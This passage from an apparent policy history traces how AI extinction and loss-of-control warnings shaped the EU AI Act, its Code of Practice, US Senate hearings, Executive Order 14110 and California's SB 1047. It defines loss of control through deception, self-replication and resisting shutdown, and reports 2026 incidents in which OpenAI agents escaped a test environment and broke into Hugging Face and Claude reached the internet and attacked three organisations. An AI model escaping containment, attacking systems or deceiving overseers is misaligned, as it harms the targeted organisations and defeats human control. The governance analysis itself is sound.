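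EU officials took the term "systemic risk" from existing EU law rather than from the AI risk debate. The Digital Services Act already required very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, and the presidency's note included draft passages explaining how the two laws would fit together. A concern that advocates had expressed in terms of civilisation and extinction thus became a category that Commission lawyers knew how to administer.

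Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December. Several details changed between the compromise and the Act that Parliament approved in March 2024.

| | Compromise of 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation above which officials presume high-impact capabilities | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A second route into the upper tier | One criterion among several in an annex |
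| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk, with adversarial testing added |
| Harms named in the definition | Products, capital, services, society, national security, public policy, public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society |

The first number, 10^26, was also the threshold in the executive order that President Biden had signed four weeks earlier. Lowering it tenfold brought more models into the upper tier, the reverse of what the three governments had asked for. They did not get their sanction-free regime either. Only their reliance on codes survived, in that developers could show compliance by following a code of practice. Mistral gained from two other changes. Developers of smaller models avoided most of the obligations Parliament had wanted for them, and open-source developers below the upper tier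 were exempted from some of the paperwork.

### What the Act requires

In the final definition, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to the interests in the table. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, so a provider could read it as covering a pandemic, a wave of disinformation, or both.

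*Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, makes the category workable by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. When the Commission estimated the cost of training at that scale in a set of questions and answers, it was tens of millions, and only a handful of companies could afford it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category, and change the threshold as technology improves.

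Providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models;
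- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Recital 110 contains the closest link to the warnings of 2023. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's edition of these articles, prints the recital alongside them. Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation but impose no duties. This one first lists major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors, then dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

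That phrase is word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had signed five weeks before the December deal. Other items in the recital, including models that copy themselves and a chain reaction affecting an entire city, follow a code of conduct that the G7 governments had issued two days before the Bletchley summit. The wording is too unusual for coincidence, the dates fit, and the Commission took part in both processes. Warnings about loss of control helped to produce the British summit, where governments agreed a mild sentence that EU drafters then copied into binding EU legislation.

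The drafters left out the declaration's word "catastrophic", and the law requires neither a pause nor a licence. They also listed bias, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy in the same recital as self-replication. They put the borrowed phrase in the part of the law with the least force, where it would have had little effect if nobody had built on it.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice did build on it. A company cannot test its model for "negative effects on society as a whole", so somebody had to decide what to measure. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code with input from companies, civil society and governments. Yoshua Bengio was a chair of one of the working groups, which Bareis and colleagues note with some disapproval. He had advised on the pause letter and signed the extinction statement, so a leading source of the warning helped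 write the official text.

The experts finished in July 2025. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for models with systemic risk, and it names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber operations;
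- harmful manipulation of people.

The experts defined loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They listed possible sources, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that improve other AI systems. The Act's articles contain hardly any of that detail.

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks. By the third draft, the experts had moved it to a list of further matters for companies to consider. Under the final version, signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the four named risks are the only ones they must fully analyse in every case.

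For each of the four, the provider must first write a safety and security framework stating which levels of risk it will accept and how it will recognise them. It must then work out how the harm could happen, run evaluations designed to bring out the model's full capabilities, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Before releasing the model in the EU, it must send the AI Office a model report with the results, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally take part, but a provider can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it cannot find anyone qualified. Deadlines for incident reports range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to a person's health.

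Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign must comply with the Act "another way" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) and persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained about this to EU leaders in November 2026 and asked for officials able to check providers' claims about computation and test results (Uuk, 2026).

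### First enforcement, and a postponement

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days before enforcement began, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

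A focusing event had already occurred in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents in September, told companies to get their models under control and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

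In October the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays her remarks from Euronews: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Virkkunen could point to incidents when she discussed such dangers, whereas von der Leyen had needed to quote a campaign's statement in September 2023.

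In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It has not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January.

Spain's draft definition of a general-purpose model in the November 2023 compromise excluded "research, development, and prototyping activities" before release, and the final Act has a similar exclusion. Both incidents happened during testing, so the exclusion may decide the outcome. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment at all. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures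 of risk assessment during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that its powers extend that far. If they are right, the rules on loss of control would not apply to internal testing, where developers are most likely to encounter it first.

Other parts of the Act have been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify compliance. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products begin in August 2028. The amendments did not change the 10^25 threshold, but they expanded the AI Office's powers. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus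 on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office now has sole oversight of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### Did talk of extinction help the companies?

Kayser-Bril, writing for AlgorithmWatch, argues that the extinction narrative drew attention away from discrimination and deepfakes. He adds that von der Leyen pushed for "watering down much of the AI Act" a few months after quoting the extinction statement. He contrasts the tactic with that of the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks it more likely that AI executives saw how powerful the narrative was and kept using it than that they secretly agreed on the strategy.

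The Commission offered a weaker compromise in November 2023 under pressure from three governments and their national companies, which argued that foundation models were not inherently dangerous. Anyone who believed AI could cause extinction had a reason to reject the governments' paper. Most of the people who warned of severe risks asked for binding rules on the models themselves.

OpenAI's private lobbying also doesn't fit the theory. In its 2022 paper, the company played down the danger of its model, as an ordinary manufacturer would, eight months before its chief executive signed the extinction statement. The provisions on systemic risk then put the heaviest duties on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose leaders had all signed, so if the statement was meant to keep regulators away, it failed. The final Act spared smaller developers most of the cost, which weakens the argument that the large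 companies welcomed rules their rivals couldn't afford.

Kayser-Bril's case is stronger as a claim about attention within the EU institutions than as one about the companies' intentions. The experts who drafted the Code demoted discrimination and kept loss of control. The AI Office was questioning companies about escaped agents in the same period that the rules on biased hiring software were delayed by sixteen months. National enforcement is also behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

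Even so, the two halves of the Act had different opponents and different timetables. The Commission justified the omnibus as simplification, an argument about cost and competitiveness that has nothing to do with extinction. Businesses across the economy buy or sell high-risk systems and had reason to want a delay, whereas the rules on systemic risk bind only a few providers, most of them American. That difference could explain the postponement even if nobody had published the extinction statement.

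## The US Senate hearings and executive order of 2023

Congress had no general AI bill under negotiation when the open letters of 2023 appeared, so senators held hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a series of six, "Oversight of AI", in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Sam Altman testified at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Altman supported licensing requirements (CNAS, 2023). Later witnesses included executives from Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, news publishers, and former employees of OpenAI and Google.

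Extreme risk came up most directly at the hearing on 25 July 2023, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Blumenthal opened by saying that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary". He said people listened politely to talk of cures and efficiency, but "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control" held their attention.

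The senators had different concerns. Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and his nightmare was that two or three corporations would control AI. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, was most interested in fake election advertisements. Blumenthal called job losses one of the worst dangers, and his first question was about the 2024 election.

Bengio and Russell both put loss of control at the centre of their opening statements. Bengio asked for licences, independent audits and restrictions on systems that posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to research defences against "rogue" AI. Russell proposed compulsory recalls of systems that violated the rules, and a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Both men had supported the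 pause letter four months earlier, but neither asked for a pause in his opening statement.

### How biology became the example

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), Amodei instead sorted the risks by time frame. Bias, misinformation and privacy were short-term problems. Large-scale misuse of AI, above all in biology, was two to three years away. The long-term risks included autonomous systems that could threaten humanity as a whole. Amodei told the senators that he had signed the extinction statement, but also that the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them hard to approach through policy. He suggested working on nearer risks first, as practice, and asked the subcommittee to concentrate on those two to three years away.

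Amodei's evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity specialists. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the researchers tested whether AI systems could supply it. The systems could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from the pace of progress and concluded that, unless developers added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years. He described the findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing, so the public could not check how well the models had done or how he had extrapolated.

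Senators had already heard the bioweapons warning in April, when Jason Matheny told an Armed Services subcommittee that new cyberweapons and bioweapons kept him up at night (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Matheny runs the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He was nonetheless sceptical of the pause. When Senator Mike Rounds asked him about the pause letter that month, he replied that a verifiable international agreement to stop would be very difficult to broker, Defense Daily reported.

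TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that senators of both parties expressed alarm at the July hearing. The headline also linked the bioweapons risk to human extinction, which Amodei had put in a separate category.

Biology was a practical example for several reasons. It involved a human wrongdoer, which the extinction statement did not, so a senator could take the danger seriously without believing that software might develop goals of its own. The danger had an approximate date, and agencies that already dealt with weapons and disease could take it on. One remedy, checking orders for synthetic DNA, did not involve regulating AI companies. The example also suited Anthropic, because the wrongdoer was someone outside the company. Still, Amodei wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, and wrote that strict standards might cause "a substantial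 slowdown in AI development".

The claim became stronger from one hearing to the next. On 19 September, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, testified to a third Senate subcommittee that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors" with biological attacks that would cause pandemics (Alstott 2023, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). Eight weeks earlier, Amodei had described only the first signs of such a capability.

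### Fifteen hours of testimony

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found a similar loss of caution when senators talked about AI's benefits. Leach analysed all six hearings, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recordings, first listing the witnesses by affiliation and then grouping passages of roughly three lines each into themes. The analysis drew on Steven Lukes, who studied how the powerful shape what other people think is in their interest, and Langdon Winner, who argued that early assumptions about a technology become hard to change later.

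Leach identified three assumptions that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up.

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification.
- AI is inevitable. William Dally of NVIDIA and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie could not go back into the bottle, and Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".
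- American AI carries American values. Leach calls this "AI nationalism". Witnesses contrasted a market-driven American approach with a Chinese one, and Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

Leach argues that these assumptions made present harms look like an acceptable trade-off and strict regulation look futile or un-American. The inevitability theme is the best supported of the three, since even Bengio and Russell talked in July about licences and recalls rather than a pause.

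The evidence for industry influence is weaker. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's table lists 21 names. Eight are labelled purely as industry, and five more, including Bengio and Marcus, are labelled as having present or past industry ties. Leach's description of the witnesses as "overwhelmingly" industry is therefore accurate only if industry is defined broadly. Leach also does not count how often each assumption came up. An analysis of hearings alone cannot show what senators believed before the witnesses spoke, and Blumenthal, for example, may already have thought a pause was hopeless.

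Belief in inevitability could also lead to calls for regulation. In July Blumenthal called for licensing, outside testing and a new agency with "real enforcement power". He said the voluntary promises that seven AI companies had just made to the White House were unspecific and unenforceable. Congress did not enact his proposals, and the next official step came from the president.

### Executive Order 14110

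President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Much of the order is about present harms. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs alongside risks to national security, and its eight guiding principles include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Extinction does not appear in either place. The material on catastrophic risk is in section 4, on safety and security.

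That section depends on a new term, the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model must have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a wide range of uses. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The drafters gave three examples of such tasks:

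- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- escaping human control or oversight by deceiving people or hiding what the model is doing.

The third example put loss of control into a presidential order, in more specific terms than the "issues of control" that governments accepted at Bletchley two days later. It describes a capability, so an official could apply it without deciding whether an AI system would ever want to escape. But the order lists it last, after two kinds of misuse that national security officials already understood.

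A model with a dangerous ability qualifies under the order even if it has safeguards. Paul Scharre explained why in a CNAS commentary (2023), writing that anyone who can modify a model can often train its safeguards away for a few hundred dollars. The law firm Covington (2023) noted that the order left some doubt about how the government would decide which models qualified.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, so he did not need a vote in Congress. The commerce secretary had 90 days to require companies that were developing or planning dual-use foundation models to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected them, who held the finished model's parameters and how securely, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look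 for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write guidance on red-team testing. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over events and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Amodei had wanted models to pass mandatory tests before release, with NIST in charge. NIST got a role, but section 4 of the order gave nobody the power to stop a release.

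Most of the rest consisted of assignments with deadlines.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Guidelines for red-team testing | 270 days |
| Department of Energy | Tools to test whether models can produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats | 270 days |
| Department of Homeland Security | An assessment of how AI could help people make such weapons, with advice on regulation | 180 days |
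| Department of Defense | A contract for a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | 120 days |
| White House science office | A framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 180 days |
| Department of Commerce | A report on models whose parameters anyone can download | 270 days |
| National security adviser and a deputy chief of staff | A draft memorandum on AI and national security | 270 days |

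Biology had been one witness's main example at the Senate hearings. The executive order gave it its own subsection and assigned work on it to several departments. Not every assignment in the order led to stricter policy. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reported that there was too little evidence to justify restricting downloadable models.

### RAND's testimony and section 4

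Alstott had given the senators six recommendations six weeks before Biden signed. Several correspond closely to section 4.

| Alstott, 19 September | Section 4, 30 October |
|---|---|
| Owners report large clusters, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Owners report clusters; Commerce proposes rules making cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers |
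| Developers meet security standards for models above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations report what security they have |
| Independent assessors review models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their own test results |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | No equivalent |
| Gene-synthesis companies check their customers | A framework encourages such checks |
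| Companies must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length | A framework encourages screening, and federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it |

The number 10^26 is the strongest textual evidence of Alstott's influence on the order, because he and the drafters could have chosen any other power of ten. The requirement to report computing clusters is weaker evidence, since other researchers had proposed similar measures. In July, CNAS (2023) had recommended tracking data centres able to produce frontier models and checking the identity of customers who used large amounts of computing power. Alstott's six recommendations contain nothing like the order's clause on evading human control, so that clause must have come from somewhere else. In July, Amodei had proposed tests for the ability to escape control.

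Alstott testified on 19 September, before the order was issued, but White House staff were probably well into drafting it by then. He had also worked at the White House on technology and national security. Politico later reported that he and other RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. If so, he may have been describing text that was already on its way into the order, and the ideas may not have reached the White House through the senators who heard him. RAND's spokesperson gave a more modest account, saying that the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

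The drafters turned Alstott's security standards and independent reviews into reports to the government. One likely reason is that a demand for information under a 1950 defence law is legally easier to defend than a licensing system that Congress never approved.

### The compute threshold

Officials could not tell whether a model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model without testing it, and they needed reports before training finished. Until Commerce set better technical conditions, the order therefore required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These specialised models can be much smaller than a general chatbot and still be relevant to weapons.

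A developer can estimate the training computation of a language model from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

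Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 but only 38% of the US threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the US threshold.

The order's threshold for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, is consistent with its threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. A cluster running at that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a training run would take longer.

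Drafters like compute thresholds because a company can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and because nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous. A high threshold also exempts almost all developers. Alstott described 10^26 operations as several times more than any AI system built up to then had used, so the biggest developers would reach it first, and universities and start-ups could ignore it.

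The threshold's main weakness is that it measures the computation used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is. In his July testimony, Amodei estimated that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match the abilities of a 10^26 model with an eighth of the computation, about 1.25 × 10^25, and would not have to report it. The threshold also misses changes after training that take little computation, including the removal of safeguards that worried Scharre. Nor does it cover most present harms, such as those from biased hiring tools, which need very little computation. Biden's order addressed the gains in efficiency by telling Commerce to update the conditions regularly, but fixed numbers in statutes are harder to change.

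### Who paid the staff

Two weeks before Biden signed the order, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised a Politico investigation into AI advisers in government. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, also had fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would constrain companies immediately.

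The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds (mostly in AI and biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy) and finds them one- or two-year placements. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows non-profits to pay their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* put Open Philanthropy's initial grant to Horizon at $2.9 million and reported that another Moskovitz foundation gave $11.8 million in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

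Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their views and leaves their work to the offices that host them. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon is a separate organisation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Some evidence supports Horizon's reply. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

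In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the broader accusation that RAND had helped write an order that protected established AI companies. RAND had received about $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI risk, and Matheny had been named a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic. Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. This is wrong, because Section 4 includes neither the safe harbour nor the power to hold back unsafe models that Alstott recommended. That power would have been the heaviest burden on companies like Anthropic.

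The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported an earlier case. While working in the White House in 2021 and 2022, Matheny used the 1970 law to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Moskovitz had been a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so in his case Open Philanthropy was not paying for his time in government.

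These facts show that both RAND and the fellows had access, but the evidence of influence is much stronger for RAND. Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", and parts of the order match RAND's published proposals. Nobody has produced a comparable document linking a fellow to a particular provision, and the senators who hosted fellows did not pass a licensing law.

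The donors may not have bought the outcome. Donors often choose people who already agree with them, and Matheny's warnings about biological weapons would have interested a White House concerned with national security regardless of who paid for his research. The White House had also obtained voluntary testing commitments from companies in July, so some federal action on frontier models was likely even without RAND. The 10^26 threshold and the detail on gene synthesis are the parts of the order most likely to have been different without its involvement.

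The funding has also polarised the field, according to Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability. She argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that policymakers now treat AI safety as a cause to embrace or resist, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

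### One signature

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through a general order cancelling many of Biden's directives (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The repeal required neither a vote by legislators nor a court ruling. Alondra Nelson condemned it as dangerous the same day in the Center for American Progress' *STATEMENT*.

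Three days later Trump signed a replacement order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and for the removal of barriers to innovation (White House, 2025). The complaint about ideological bias fits the principles on equity and civil rights in Biden's order much better than its provisions on biological weapons. But Biden had put both in one document, so the reporting duty ended with the rest. Acting without Congress had let him move quickly, but it also meant that no statute protected the result. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained that presidents had created and revoked the rules for frontier models several times "simply by the stroke of a pen".

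Parts of the order survived in other documents. Biden had separately issued the national security memorandum that section 4 called for, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's replacement order kept the same legal definition of artificial intelligence, which came from an existing statute. The 10^26 threshold had appeared in Spain's draft of the EU AI Act within a month of the order's signing, and California's legislators later wrote it into state law.

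The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release, according to Fortune (2026). NIST already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies and officials continued to test models before release after the legal duty to report results had ended.

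The purpose of the testing had narrowed, though. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order selects models by their hacking ability, which officials measure with a classified benchmark. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety to security against threats such as cyberattacks. In July 2026 it still listed mandatory testing before release as an option Congress might consider, three years after Amodei had asked for it.

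## California and New York: how catastrophic risk was written into statute

A statute is harder to cancel than an executive order. In February 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have turned some of the order's ideas into law. Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, which Wiener represents, so California could regulate them without waiting for Congress. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A milder successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, and New York then adopted much of its text.

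### An advocacy group becomes a sponsor

In California an outside organisation can sponsor a bill by proposing the idea, helping with the drafting and campaigning for votes. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The Action Fund is the lobbying affiliate of the center behind the extinction statement. That statement had not named a remedy, but the affiliate was now promoting a specific one. The sponsorship was public, so there is open evidence that these advocates had access.

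The bill also drew on concepts from Biden's order, as Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, noted. The bill's numerical thresholds for training runs and computing clusters are the same as the order's, so they were almost certainly copied.

Wiener did not present the bill as protection against extinction. He called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), does not mention extinction either. It defines four kinds of "critical harm":

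- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would be committing a serious enough crime;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

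The third kind of harm put the loss-of-control narrative into terms a court could use. A judge would have asked whether the same conduct by a person would be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, without having to decide whether the model had goals of its own. The drafters set no number for "mass casualties" and left the fourth kind of harm open-ended, so a court would have had to decide what each covered.

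The philosopher David Thorstad, by contrast, describes the bill in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) as "aimed largely at addressing hypothesized existential risks" and argues that such policies need a stronger argument. He accepts that power would help AI systems achieve many different goals, but he objects that this does not show they would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, any more than the usefulness of money shows that most people would rob a bank. That is a fair challenge to some of the bill's supporters, but the bill doesn't depend on the claim he rejects. If a criminal had used a model to cause $500 million of damage to a power grid, that would have met the bill's definition.

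### What developers would have had to do

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. It set duties for developers at each stage, from before training to after release.

Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write and publish a safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and every copy of the model it controlled. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement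 of compliance, and the developer would have reported safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could have sued for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, the limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds.

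Earlier drafts were stricter in some ways. A spring version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) included a "positive safety determination", a developer's conclusion that it could rule out hazardous capabilities. By August legislators had replaced this with "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law under which developers are judged on whether their precautions were sensible, not on whether the model was safe. Anthropic also obtained amendments that limited penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

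### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Some opponents argued that the state should regulate harmful uses instead of the models, as British ministers and three EU governments had argued in 2023. OpenAI added that national security was a matter for the federal government.

Meta and other supporters of open models objected that a duty to prevent misuse might stop a company from publishing a model's parameters at all, because it cannot control what others do with them. The final bill partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the duty of reasonable care still extended to many modified versions.

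The bill had supporters and opponents both inside and outside the industry. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic member of Congress from San Francisco, criticised it as a threat to innovation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it, but the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that it would damage academic research and open-source development. Both houses of the legislature passed it by about three to one.

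Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

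The narrative had persuaded the governor of the danger, but he did not accept this solution. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," he wrote, and he said that safety protocols "must be adopted".

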